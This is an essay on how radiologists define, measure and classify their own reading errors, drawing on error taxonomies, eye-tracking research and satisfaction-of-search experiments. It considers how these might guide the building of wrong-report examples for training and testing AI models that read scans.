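# Using radiologists' error classifications to decide which AI errors matter

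## What counts as an error in reading a scan, and how often does one occur?

Radiologists are doctors who read medical images, such as X-ray pictures (radiographs), computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and write reports on them for the doctors who treat the patient. Since the 1940s they have studied their own mistakes, including how often they happen, what kinds there are, and why a trained person overlooks something in plain view. AI models now read scans too, and they also make mistakes. A catalogue of how people misread scans might help developers decide which wrong answers to train a model against and which to look for in safety tests. But developers first need to know what radiologists mean by an error, and radiologists don't all mean the same thing.

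### What is in a report

A radiology report has two main parts. The findings describe what the radiologist saw. The impression is the conclusion, usually a likely diagnosis and sometimes a recommendation. Some physicians read only the impression, according to *Errors in Radiology* (2024), a review of the subject, so the patient's doctor may never learn of a finding that the impression leaves out. One of the common faults listed in *RadCoT*, a study of error detection in reports, is a liver cyst that appears in the findings but not in the impression.

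Radiologists also compare the scan with earlier ones, because a spot that has grown since last year means something different from one that has looked the same for ten years. *Bias in Radiology* (Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury, 2018) cites evidence that looking at earlier scans has diagnostic value in 89% of examinations.

Suppose a patient with a fever and a cough has a chest radiograph. It shows pneumonia in the right lower lobe, the bottom part of the right lung, and a nodule, a round spot about a centimetre across, at the top of the left lung. The nodule is also visible on a chest radiograph from a year earlier, but the radiologist who read that one reported the lungs as clear. A good report on the new radiograph describes both abnormalities and notes that the nodule was already there a year ago. Its impression gives pneumonia as the likely cause of the fever and recommends a CT scan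 of the nodule, which could be an early cancer.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reproduces a chest radiograph with a cancer in the left upper lobe that the radiologist did not report.

### How anyone knows that a report is wrong

Suppose the radiologist reports the pneumonia and leaves out the nodule. To call this an error, someone has to establish that the nodule was there and that it mattered. The strongest proof is pathology, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026), which draws heavily on the human field, lists other forms of evidence, including surgical findings, laboratory tests, the later course of the illness, and repeated or different imaging.

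A second kind of scan is often the practical way to check what the first should have shown. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used chest CTs from 940 patients to decide what their chest radiographs should have revealed. It excluded abnormalities that a radiograph does not normally show, such as nodules under 6 millimetres. That exclusion matters because a reader can't fairly be blamed for missing what the image does not contain.

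For most reports no such proof exists, so the standard is the judgment of other radiologists. Brady says an error is commonly defined as an interpretation that differs substantially from the consensus of one's peers, and calls even this definition loose.

In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947), the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy had five experts look for signs of tuberculosis on 1,256 chest films. One expert called 50 of the films positive and another called 100. When the experts reread the films two to three months later, 22% of those that one expert called positive were films he had missed the first time. Nobody knew who really had tuberculosis, and the only ways to find out were the techniques under study. Yerushalmy therefore counted a film as positive if at least three of the five experts called it positive, which gave 61 positives.

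A vote of this kind cancels out individual lapses. It does nothing about a mistake that most readers share, and Burti and colleagues warn that two readers can agree and both be wrong. A Stockholm hospital supplied a good example. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, went back over 3,902 head CTs that two radiologists had each read in turn, and ran three AI systems on them to look for bleeding in the skull. Eight patients had a bleed that both radiologists had missed and at least one AI system had flagged. Without the AI systems, those eight scans would have gone down as correct normal reports. (A bleed that all five readers missed still would: the researchers accepted unanimous negatives without looking again.)

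### Error, discrepancy and hindsight

A *discrepancy* is a difference between one reader's report and another's. An *error* is a report that is wrong by some adequate standard. Many discrepancies are not errors, because the image leaves room for two reasonable opinions. *Errors in Radiology* counts a report as an error only if the radiologist had everything needed for the correct diagnosis and still missed it, with no room for disagreement.

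Much of the published data is about discrepancies. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants reviewed 993 CT and MRI examinations that trainees had reported overnight, and disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5%). They rated 88 of the disagreements minor. The other 56 (5.6% of the examinations) were serious enough to change the patient's treatment, and 18 of these (1.8%) were major. The error rate could therefore be given as 14.5%, 5.6% or 1.8%, depending on which disagreements are counted, and all three figures assume that the consultant was right.

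*Hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe that they would have predicted it, also makes errors harder to judge. *Errors in Radiology* compares it to the children's book *Where is Wally?*, in which Wally is hard to find in the crowd but impossible not to see once found. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues of earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) from women with newly diagnosed breast cancer. Reviewers identified signs of cancer in 41% of these images when they read them blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings.

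In the invented case, a reviewer holding the new film knows where to look on the earlier one and will probably find the nodule obvious. The fair test is whether other radiologists, given only the earlier film, would have reported it. We assume that most of them would have, so the earlier reading of "clear" was an error and not just a discrepancy.

### Perceptual and interpretive errors

Radiologists divide their errors into two broad kinds. In a *perceptual error*, the reader does not notice, or at least does not report, an abnormality that is visible on the image. In an *interpretive error*, the reader notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means or how much it matters. Many papers call the second kind "cognitive", and some use "interpretive error" for any mistake in reading a scan. The invented patient goes without a CT scan whether the radiologist fails to report the nodule (a perceptual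 error) or reports it but dismisses it as an old scar (an interpretive error).

Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and interpretive errors at 20–40%. In *Neurocognitive Mechanism of Perceptual Errors in Radiologists*, Bruno, Krupinski and colleagues (2026) put the perceptual share at 70–80%.

These shares are weaker evidence about perception than they seem. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, point out that some readers look straight at an abnormality for long enough to take it in, then decide that it is nothing. Strictly speaking, that is an error of decision rather than perception. But researchers can distinguish the two only with eye-tracking equipment, which reading rooms do not have, so in practice they call every omission perceptual. The safest reading of "60–80%" is that in most errors the abnormality is missing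 from the report.

### How the error rate can be both 30% and 4%

Brady gives two often-cited figures for the overall error rate, about 30% in retrospective studies and 3–5% in day-to-day work. At 4%, the roughly one billion examinations done worldwide each year would contain 40 million errors.

Both figures go back to Leo Henry Garland, a California radiologist who began publishing on the subject in 1949. Busby and colleagues cite his 1959 article for an error rate of 32% for abnormal chest radiographs, and 3–4% once normal films are included. The 32% oddly adds two rates with different denominators. Readers missed disease in 30% of the films that showed it, and made *overcalls* (reports of an abnormality that is not there) on 2% of the films that did not. Later authors mostly quote the 30%.

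The two rates have different denominators. Let p be the share of studies that are abnormal, m the share of abnormal studies that the reader gets wrong, and f the share of normal studies that the reader overcalls. Then the error rate over all studies is

p × m + (1 − p) × f

If 13% of 1,000 studies are abnormal, a reader who misreads 30% of those 130 studies makes 39 errors. Ignoring overcalls, this reader's error rate is 30% among abnormal studies but 3.9% among all studies. If the reader also overcalls 2% of the 870 normal studies, which is Garland's rate, that adds about 17 errors and brings the overall rate to 5.6%, a little above the usual range.

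The Stockholm data show this with real patients. Of the 3,902 head CTs, 176 showed a bleed. The first reader, typically a trainee, missed 24 of them, or 14%, and raised 21 false alarms. Those 45 errors are about 1.2% of all the scans. The gap between the two percentages is wider in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, which concerns blood clots in the lungs that happened to show up on heart scans. The original reports had missed 10 of 22 clots, which is 45% of the patients with a clot and 0.7% of the 1,534 scans.

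I would not lean too hard on the 13%, which is simply a number that makes the sum come out.

The two rates also differ because of how errors are found. In daily work, an error is usually found only when a second reader disagrees, so mistakes that both readers make go uncounted. In Stockholm, comparing only the two radiologists would have shown the first reader missing 16 of 168 bleeds, or 10%, instead of 24 of 176, or 14%. Retrospective studies tend to raise the measured error rate, because the researchers often know that disease is present, and hindsight makes it look easier to see.

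The error rate also varies between studies, so 30% is not a fixed figure. Among the studies of lung cancer on chest radiographs that Brady tabulates, one found that readers had missed 19% and another 40%, and Bruno and colleagues mention studies with rates of up to 70%. But Bruno and colleagues write that the prevalence of perceptual error has not appreciably changed since Garland first described it, even though scanners have improved for decades.

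A 2010 study from Massachusetts General Hospital also makes it hard to blame these errors on a few bad readers. Brady reports that three experienced abdominal radiologists re-read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. They had reported half of the scans themselves, and colleagues had reported the other half. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

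The study was small, and it measured discrepancies rather than confirmed errors. Still, when one person gives two contradictory accounts of the same scan, at least one must be wrong, and we can know this without a pathology result. If all of the 32% were contradictions of fact, the average error rate per reading would be at least 16%. Some were presumably changes of opinion on questions with no clear answer, so the true minimum is lower.

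### Three terms from AI

A *vision-language model* is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. If someone gives it the invented patient's radiograph and asks for a report, it writes one. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) write in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* that hospitals and companies are adopting such models for radiographs, CT, MRI and pathology slides faster than anyone is developing reliable ways to evaluate how they fail.

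A *hallucination* is model output that the input or established fact does not support, such as a report of fluid around the invented patient's left lung when there is none. Definitions differ, especially on whether omissions count. Alshahrani and Behzad define a hallucination as coherent output without support in the image or the patient's clinical context. This seems to exclude omissions, yet they list missed findings among their examples. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for chest radiographs, explicitly includes omissions, which make up 30% of its 44,888 recorded hallucinations, while fabricated findings make up 50%.

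A *targeted negative* is a deliberately wrong example that contains one chosen class of error and is used to train or test a model. The data set released with *Beyond the First Read* (2025) contains simulated but realistic visual misses on chest radiographs, built for work on software that checks a radiologist's reading afterwards. For the invented patient, the simplest targeted negative is the good report with every mention of the nodule deleted and the text about the pneumonia unchanged.

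## How have radiologists classified their own errors?

A radiologist who reports a patient's pneumonia but misses a nodule has made a perceptual error, but that label doesn't explain why. The pneumonia may have seemed to account for the fever, or the radiologist may have trusted last year's report of clear lungs. Most classifications try to record the cause along with the mistake, because hospitals need to know what causes mistakes in order to reduce them. Putting mistakes and causes in one list creates problems, and the most widely used classification has many of these problems.

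### Renfrew's problem cases

Some radiology departments hold problem case conferences, where radiologists review cases that went wrong. In *Error in radiology* (1992), Renfrew and colleagues classified 182 cases from a US teaching hospital's conferences between August 1986 and October 1990. They counted 126 "perceptual" errors and 56 mishaps, of which 38 were complications and 18 were failures of communication.

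Renfrew's team used "perceptual" more broadly than later authors do. The 126 errors they called perceptual were 64 false negatives (missed abnormalities), 15 false positives (overcalls) and 47 misclassifications, in which the radiologist presumably saw something but misidentified it. Only the 64 misses are perceptual errors in the usual sense.

The team also identified causes, including not consulting old scans or reports, an incomplete clinical history, an abnormality outside the area of interest, and stopping the search after finding the first abnormality. They classified the cases with a system about 20 years old and again with a newer one, and concluded that the sources of error had changed very little. Departmental rules seemed to help more with mishaps than with reading, because no rule can make a radiologist notice a nodule. Seven non-perceptual errors happened because someone had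 not followed an established routine, and in nine cases the department set up a new routine after a complication.

### Kim and Mansfield's twelve classes

*Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014) revised Renfrew's classification and, according to *Errors in Radiology*, added five classes. Two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations from July 2002 to January 2010 with delayed diagnoses, meaning that a radiologist had missed something that was found later. They found 1,269 errors (some accounts give 1,279). According to Brady, the study took place at a US Army medical centre, and all the errors were made by faculty radiologists, not trainees. The title refers to repeated misses. In 196 of the 656 cases, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later scan, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*.

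The definitions below follow a table in *Let us talk about mistakes* that Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024) derived from the paper. The share for complications follows from Sorantin's figures. The other shares come from Brady and from *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024).

| Class | Share of errors | Definition | In the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
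| Under-reading | 42% | The reader does not report a visible abnormality | The report does not mention the nodule |
| Satisfaction of search | 22% | The reader finds one abnormality and misses another | The reader finds the pneumonia and looks no further |
| Faulty reasoning | 9% | The reader recognizes a finding as abnormal but gives it the wrong cause | The reader takes the nodule for a second patch of pneumonia |
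| Location | 7% | The reader misses a finding outside the area of interest | The reader studies the lower lungs and skips the top of the left one |
| Satisfaction of report | 6% | The reader relies too much on an earlier report and misses a finding | The reader repeats last year's "lungs clear" for the left lung |
| Prior examination | 5% | The reader misses a finding after failing to consult earlier scans or reports | The reader never opens last year's film, which shows the same spot |
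| Lack of knowledge | 3% | The reader sees a finding but does not know enough to explain it correctly | The reader calls the nodule a scar, not knowing how an early cancer can look |
| History | 2% | The reader misses a finding because the clinical history is wrong or incomplete | Nobody tells the reader that the patient smokes |
| Technique | 2% | The limits of the examination hide the finding | The film is too blurred to show the nodule |
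| Complacency | 1% | The reader over-reads: sees a finding but gives it the wrong cause | The reader takes the shadow of a nipple for a second nodule |
| Complication | under 1% | A procedure harms the patient | A needle biopsy of the nodule makes the lung collapse |
| Poor communication | 0.08% | The reader is right, but the message does not reach the patient's doctor | The doctor never receives the advice to order a CT scan |

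The 0.08% for poor communication is one error out of 1,269.

A "location" error means that the reader failed to look where the finding was, not that they named the wrong place. Brady notes that many of these misses were on the first or last image of a CT or MRI series, which suggests that radiologists were not paying full attention at the start or the end.

"Technique" is an odd category in the list because it hardly describes an error by the radiologist. Radiopaedia, an online reference work for radiologists, uses it only for missed abnormalities that nobody could identify even in retrospect.

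"Complacency" is a worse term, because authors disagree about what it means. Radiopaedia and Sorantin's table both define it, in the same words, as over-reading and misinterpretation in which the reader identifies a finding but attributes it to the wrong cause. They define faulty reasoning almost identically, adding only that the reader recognizes the finding as abnormal. That distinction seems too slight to sort cases by. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* renames the class "false-positive or over-reading error" and applies it when the reader gives a finding more clinical weight than it deserves. In Medality's *Research and Classification of Errors*, a recorded lecture for radiologists, the speaker uses "complacency" for relying on an earlier report, which is a different class.

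The nipple shadow in the table fits both the common wording and the new name, because the reader sees something real, attributes it to the wrong cause and overstates its importance. "Overcall" is the safer term for anyone building tests.

### One nodule, six classes

If a radiologist reports a patient's pneumonia but leaves out a visible nodule at the top of the left lung, the omission is an under-reading error. It is also a satisfaction of search error if the radiologist stopped searching after finding the pneumonia, and a location error if they barely glanced at the top of the left lung. If they read last year's report but did not open last year's film, it is both a satisfaction of report error and a prior examination error. If nobody mentioned that the patient smokes, it is also a history error. All six labels can apply to this one omission, and the radiologist's report would be the same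 whichever of them did.

Kim and Mansfield's data also include a single miss counted as two errors. The Medality lecture describes the case, in which a patient with pain in the side had a CT scan to look for kidney stones. The radiologist correctly reported no stones but missed a subtle abnormality in the muscle beside the spine. A month later it had grown much larger, and it turned out to be a rare cancer. The miss was classified as both an under-reading error and a location error.

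So the 1,269 "errors" are better thought of as labels on 656 examinations. About 67% of the examinations had more than one type of error, according to the lecture, and nearly all of the others had only under-reading. Sorantin and colleagues report that 82% of examinations involved under-reading and 44% involved satisfaction of search. These are the same data as the 42% and 22% in the table, divided by the number of examinations instead of the number of labels.

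The classes overlap because under-reading describes what went wrong, while satisfaction of search, satisfaction of report and lack of knowledge are reasons it went wrong. Location is partly a description and partly a reason. The six classes that could apply to the missing nodule account for 84% of all labels. A developer can imitate errors in all six by deleting a finding from a good report, but the edited report won't show why the finding was missed.

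Mixing causes with results also weakens a conclusion people often draw from these figures. The Medality speaker argues from the 3% for lack of knowledge that more teaching would not make a huge difference to the error rate. That may well be true, and in *256 Shades of gray*, Bruno (2017) counts decades of continuing education among the failed remedies. But the 3% covers only findings that the reader saw and misunderstood. A reader who doesn't know what an early cancer looks like may never notice one, and reviewers would record that as under-reading. Bruno quotes a saying popular with radiologists, "one sees what one knows". If the saying is right, lack of knowledge also causes some of the 42% of errors recorded as under-reading.

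### How a case gets into the file

Kim and Mansfield included only examinations in which a diagnosis had been delayed. Overcalls rarely delay a diagnosis. If a radiologist reports a nodule that does not exist, the patient has an unnecessary CT scan, but no diagnosis comes late. The 1% for complacency is therefore very weak evidence of how often radiologists overcall.

Other data suggest that radiologists overcall much more often than Kim and Mansfield found. Renfrew's conferences covered a wider range of problem cases, and 15 of the 126 reading errors (12%) were false positives. In the Stockholm study of head CTs, researchers compared the readings of every scan, and nearly half of the first reader's errors were overcalls. A developer who copied Kim and Mansfield's proportions into a training set would write 42 examples of under-reading for every overcall.

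The 42% also doesn't measure how often radiologists miss things. Calculating that rate would require the total number of examinations the hospital read in those years. Sorantin and colleagues present the figures for different types of scan as error rates too, but AuntMinnie's counts show that they are shares of the 656 examinations in the file, of which 354 (54%) were radiographs and only nine (1%) were ultrasound. A hospital that takes more radiographs than anything else will collect more missed diagnoses on radiographs, even if its radiologists read them well. Ultrasound also features little in complaints about cancer imaging. Iannessi and colleagues suggest that this may be because nobody can objectively reassess an ultrasound examination afterwards, which would also keep ultrasound errors out of a hospital's file.

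Most errors probably never enter a collection like Kim and Mansfield's. The Medality speaker says that the two had no very systematic way of collecting cases and added one whenever they became aware of it. Bruno estimates that a full-time radiologist makes close to 700 errors a year, based on about 18,000 examinations and an error rate of 4%. That is more than the 656 examinations with errors that a whole medical centre collected in seven and a half years. Bruno thinks the vast majority of errors go undetected or do no harm. The collected errors are those that somebody noticed, and there is no reason to expect the rest to have the same mix of causes.

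Two other collections show how much the mix of error types can vary. In *Common patterns in 558 diagnostic radiology errors* (2012), Donald and Barnard reviewed 92 months of cases from their department's discrepancy meetings. They classed 447 errors (80%) as perceptual and 111 as interpretive. Missed lung nodules, like the one in the invented example, made up 40% of the errors in chest X-ray reports. They judged by consensus that 44% of the 558 errors were not subtle.

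Taylor, Voss and colleagues (2011), in *Diagnostic errors in pediatric radiology*, studied 265 cases in children and got a very different result. They included any clinically significant diagnosis that was delayed, wrong or missed, and classified the errors as perceptual, cognitive, system-related or unavoidable. Of 484 errors, 258 were cognitive and 165 were perceptual.

| Collection | How a case got in | Finding missed | Finding misjudged or overcalled | Other |
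| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renfrew and colleagues | Problem case conference | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Kim and Mansfield | Delayed diagnosis | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Donald and Barnard | Discrepancy meeting | 80% | 20% | none |
| Taylor and colleagues | Delayed, wrong or missed diagnosis | 34% | 53% | 13% |

The columns don't match perfectly because each team defined its categories differently. Even allowing for that, the share of missed findings varies too much, from 34% to 84%, to be a fixed property of human vision.

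Some of the spread comes from how errors are counted. Taylor's team recorded exactly one perceptual error in each of the 165 cases that had any, but an average of 1.7 cognitive errors in each of 151 cases. Counting cases instead of errors puts perceptual errors ahead, with 62% of the children's cases involving a perceptual error and 57% a cognitive one. In a later article, *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, Taylor (2017) puts the perceptual share in the literature at 48–80%, citing Donald and Barnard and the 2011 study. The 80% comes from Donald and Barnard, so the 48% presumably comes from the 2011 study's 265 cases. If so, there are three perceptual figures for the same children, 34%, 48% and 62%.

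### Would two raters choose the same class?

Kim and Mansfield's two radiologists settled the classes by consensus, which is reasonable but doesn't show how often they disagreed before discussion. There seems to be no published figure for how often independent raters pick the same one of the twelve classes. It would be easy to produce one by having two radiologists classify the same hundred cases separately and comparing their answers.

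Published classifications group the same kind of error differently. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* includes a chest radiograph of a two-week-old premature baby, taken to check the position of a feeding tube. The tube was in the right place, but the radiologist missed a healing fracture of the left upper arm at the edge of the image. Kim and Mansfield class this kind of miss as a location error. Taylor calls it "visual isolation" and treats it as a form of search satisfaction. Iannessi and colleagues put location errors under failures to collect data, alongside missing patient histories and poor scanning technique.

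Experts also disagree about which broad category satisfaction of search belongs to. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* lists it with perceptual errors that are "related to thinking bias". A text from the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS) places it under premature closure, a reasoning error in which the radiologist treats a first conclusion as final. Since experts disagree about whether it is perceptual, two raters reviewing old scans probably will too.

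Those raters would also have to guess at causes, because an old report can show that the radiologist described a pneumonia and omitted a nodule, but not that finding the pneumonia caused the omission. The same radiologist might have missed the nodule on an otherwise normal film. The 22% for satisfaction of search is best read as the share of labels for cases in which a reader found one abnormality and missed another. Only experiments can test whether readers miss the second abnormality because they are satisfied with finding the first, as the name implies. The Medality speaker, citing eye-tracking research, thinks the name is wrong.

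### Sorting by stage

Iannessi and colleagues complain that the twelve classes do not follow the order in which things go wrong. They propose three main groups: data, analysis and communication. They split analysis into *detection*, where the reader misses a finding that is visible in retrospect, and *characterization*, where the reader sees a finding but does not recognize its clinical significance. Regrouping Kim and Mansfield's figures this way puts 16% of errors under data, 70% under detection, 13% under characterization and almost none under communication.

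One of their own cases shows why it helps to separate the data from the analysis. A radiologist read a follow-up scan of a 53-year-old patient with melanoma, not knowing that surgeons had earlier stabilized the patient's spine through the breastbone. The radiologist mistook the resulting damage to the bone for a metastasis. The history class in Sorantin's table covers only findings that the reader missed, but this reader reported a cancer that was not there. The case is easy to describe with one entry for the cause (missing history) and another for the result (an overcall).

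Someone who knows what the image shows can usually tell detection errors from characterization errors by reading the report, which either omits the nodule or misinterprets it. Eye tracking would reclassify some omissions as characterization errors, but two raters working from text should agree on this distinction more often than on a choice among twelve classes. The distinction also applies to any report, whether from a human or a machine, without assumptions about what the reader of the image was thinking.

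Brook and colleagues, whose scheme Sorantin's article also describes, sort errors by who or what is responsible. They separate latent errors, which are faults built into the system, from active errors, which people make. External causes, such as power failures, and patient-related causes each have their own group. This scheme is useful for running a department but does not help much with deciding what a wrong report should look like, because a missed nodule and an imaginary one are both active errors.

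### Left and right

None of the twelve classes fits a *laterality error*, in which the report names the wrong side of the body. Suppose the radiologist sees the nodule, suspects an early cancer, and recommends a CT scan, but writes "right lung" instead of "left lung". The radiologist detected and characterized the nodule correctly, and the doctor received the report. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* acknowledges that swapping left and right can lead to severe medical errors, but excludes such mistakes from its review as careless slips of terminology.

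Minal Jagtiani Sangwaiya and colleagues counted the radiology reports at Massachusetts General Hospital that gave the wrong side of the body in at least one section, for instance by placing a lesion on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression. Shapiro (2009), in *Side Discrepancy Errors in Radiology Reports Rare But Often Clinically Significant*, gives the total as 88 in more than a million reports, or fewer than one in 11,000. Health Imaging's *Radiologists infrequently misidentify body side of lesion* adds that the researchers considered about half of the errors clinically important, and that most went uncorrected during a year of follow-up. Mammography was the most common source, and the researchers could not explain why.

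The true number is certainly higher. In Medical Xpress' *Side discrepancy errors in radiology reports rare but often clinically significant* (2009), Sangwaiya says that most published counts of medical errors rely on self-reports or surveys and may be too low by a factor of 20 or more. Multiplying the 88 by 20 would still give fewer than two errors per thousand reports, though there is no particular reason to think 20 is the right factor here. The study did not account for errors that nobody had recognized, and comparing a report's sections reveals only contradictions between them. If the radiologist placed the invented patient's nodule in the right lung throughout the report, the study would count the mistake only if someone had gone back to the image and corrected the report.

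## Why do trained readers miss findings they could see?

An old report can show that a radiologist left out a nodule, but not why. To find the reasons, researchers have tracked radiologists' eyes to learn whether the reader ever looked at the missed finding. In experiments, they have also changed one thing about the scan or the reader's task and counted the extra misses.

### Where the eyes went

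In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the eye movements of radiologists searching chest films for lung nodules. When a person looks at an image, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*) and then jump to another, and they see fine detail only near the spot where their eyes rest. So for each nodule a reader did not report, the team checked whether the reader's eyes had rested within 2.8 degrees of it (roughly 3 centimetres on the film at a reading distance of about 60 centimetres), and for how long.

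*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. In about 30% of the misses, the reader's eyes never came near the nodule. The team called these *search errors*. In about 25%, the eyes rested near the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds. The team called these *recognition errors*, because the reader had looked at the nodule without picking it out from the background. In the remaining 45%, the eyes stayed for more than 600 milliseconds. The team called these *decision errors*, because they took the longer look to mean that the reader had noticed something and wrongly dismissed it.

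In the invented case, the radiologist might never have looked at the top of the left lung, or glanced at the nodule and moved on, or studied it and decided it was a blood vessel.

The claim that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual depends on counting every omission as perceptual. If 45% of all omissions were decision errors, which belong with the interpretive errors, the perceptual share would fall to between 33% and 44%. But the 45% figure may well not hold for all omissions, since Kundel's team studied only nodules on chest films.

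### What would prevent each miss

*Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) describes an experiment in which Kundel's team tried to reduce search errors by making radiologists look at more of the image. The team divided chest films into six sections and had radiologists view them section by section. The radiologists found no more nodules than they did on whole films, and they made 37% more false-positive reports.

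Trained readers probably miss findings they could see because they judge a suspicious spot by comparing it with normal anatomy elsewhere on the film, such as the end of a rib. Carmody and his colleagues looked for these comparisons in eye-tracking records, counting each time a reader's eyes left a nodule, travelled at least 5 degrees away and came back. Readers did this with 19% of the nodules they reported confidently, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they looked at but did not report. Most of the misses in that last group therefore came after a second look. The experiment was small, with four radiologists and six abnormal images shown repeatedly, but it supports the idea that readers often leave out a finding because they decided against reporting it.

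In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) note that radiologists tend to look at less of an image as they become more expert. People also have a poor memory of what they skipped. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought they had looked. The participants did no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked.

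To correct a recognition error, something has to bring the reader back to the spot, such as a second reader or software that marks suspicious areas. Looking longer may not be enough. When Carmody and colleagues marked the place in advance and showed the film for 60 to 480 milliseconds, readers stopped getting better at identifying nodules after 180 milliseconds. Even at 480 milliseconds, they recognized the faintest nodules only about half the time.

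Preventing a decision error takes better judgment, which might come from an earlier film, a second opinion or more experience of what early cancers look like. Eye tracking can also help, because a long look at a spot the reader doesn't report is a warning sign. Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski showed radiologists where their eyes had lingered, and Wu and Wolfe report that this improved their readings. In other settings, telling people where they had looked didn't help much.

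### Doubts about the three categories

The split is not always 30/25/45. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, writes that researchers traditionally regard the three kinds of error as about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung.

In another study, *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists as they looked for nodules on chest images, and found no search errors. The radiologists looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half as long as they looked at the ones they found. The missed nodules were also no harder to see. The researchers scored each nodule on its size, contrast and edge sharpness, and in the full group of seven radiologists the missed and detected nodules had similar scores.

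Manning's team counted a miss as a decision error if the reader's eyes stayed on the abnormality for more than one second, and 65% of misses met that limit. Kundel's team had used 600 milliseconds, and Wolfe gives the limit as about half a second. Changing the limit can reclassify recognition errors as decision errors, or the reverse, even though the readers did nothing different. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, doubt that any single limit can be right, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. They describe how Kevin Berbaum's group tried to avoid using a limit by having radiologists talk through their search aloud. Fewer misses then appeared to be decision errors, but talking also changed how well the radiologists read, so the method interfered with what it was meant to measure.

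The 2.8-degree circle is also debatable. In one experiment reviewed by Wu and Wolfe, people still detected about half as many nodules when the nodules were 5 degrees from where they were looking. In another, radiologists who saw a chest film for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to look around it, classified about 70% of films correctly. Readers can evidently get some information from parts of the film they never look at directly.

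Newer imaging machines have changed the task. A chest CT is a stack of up to several hundred images that the radiologist scrolls through. Wolfe's laboratory tracked the eye movements of 24 radiologists as they did this and found two styles. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one region while scrolling quickly through the whole stack, then do the same in another region. "Scanners" look all over each image and move through the stack slowly, perhaps only once. The laboratory could not tell from the data which style works better. Wolfe saw signs that search errors make up a larger share of misses in stacks than on flat films, which would make sense because a stack makes findings less ambiguous but gives the reader much more to look at.

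In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (2015), Rubin, Roos and colleagues put 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimetres across, into 40 lung CTs and had 13 radiologists look for them. On average, the radiologists' eyes came within about 3 centimetres of only 26.7% of the lung tissue. One reader looked near 100 of the nodules and recognized 47, so 57 of that reader's 110 misses (52%) were search errors, meaning the reader never looked near the nodule. Another looked near 124 and recognized 103, so 33 of that reader's 54 misses (61%) were search errors. Both shares are well above the 30% that Kundel's team found on film.

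Van De Luecht and Reed (2021) reached a different conclusion in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, a review of eye-tracking studies of both films and CT. They concluded that incomplete search was not responsible for the missed nodules, and that decision errors were the largest group at 30–45%. Rubin's team placed its nodules at random, so radiologists could not use their knowledge of where nodules usually appear, which may have made search errors more common.

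### Satisfaction of search

In the 1960s radiologists suggested that a reader who finds one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. Nobody tested the idea for about 30 years, until Berbaum's group designed an experiment that others have copied ever since.

The group took chest films that each contained a real abnormality and made a second version of each, identical except for a simulated lung nodule. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers compared how well they detected the original abnormality in each. Using the same film twice matters because a patient with two abnormalities may differ from a patient with one in other ways, such as having a more cluttered film. The researchers added nodules because they could fake few other abnormalities convincingly.

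For the invented patient, the equivalent would be to remove the pneumonia from a copy of the radiograph. If radiologists report the nodule more often on the copy, the pneumonia was causing some of them to miss it on the original.

#### How big is the effect?

According to Adamo and colleagues, one study of chest films found 20% more recognition errors when a film showed several abnormalities. Laboratory versions of the task give more exact estimates. In these, people with no medical training search for Ts among L-like shapes. Some displays contain both a conspicuous T and a faint one, and others contain only the faint one.

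Early laboratory studies exaggerated the effect. Many researchers counted only displays in which the person found the conspicuous T first, which left out the displays in which the faint T was easiest to find. Suppose someone always finds the conspicuous T and finds the faint one in 80 of 100 displays, 20 times before the conspicuous T and 60 times after it. Leaving out those 20 displays gives 60 hits in 80, so the hit rate seems to drop from 80% to 75% even though neither T affected the other.

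Becker and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the hit rate to expect if the two targets do not interfere. Let a be the share of two-target displays in which the person finds the faint T. Among the displays in which they find both, let s be the share in which the faint T comes second. The expected hit rate is

a × s / (a × s + 1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and s = 0.75, this gives the 75% in the example. Only a hit rate below the expected rate is evidence of satisfaction of search.

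Adamo's review compares the methods on a single data set using Cohen's d, a measure of effect size on which 0.8 counts as large. The effect was 0.93 when researchers included every display in which the person found the conspicuous T at some point, and 1.63 when they required the person to find it first. Becker's correction made the effect much smaller but did not remove it. Berbaum's experiments on films avoid this bias because they do not use the order in which readers find things.

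#### Where it failed to replicate

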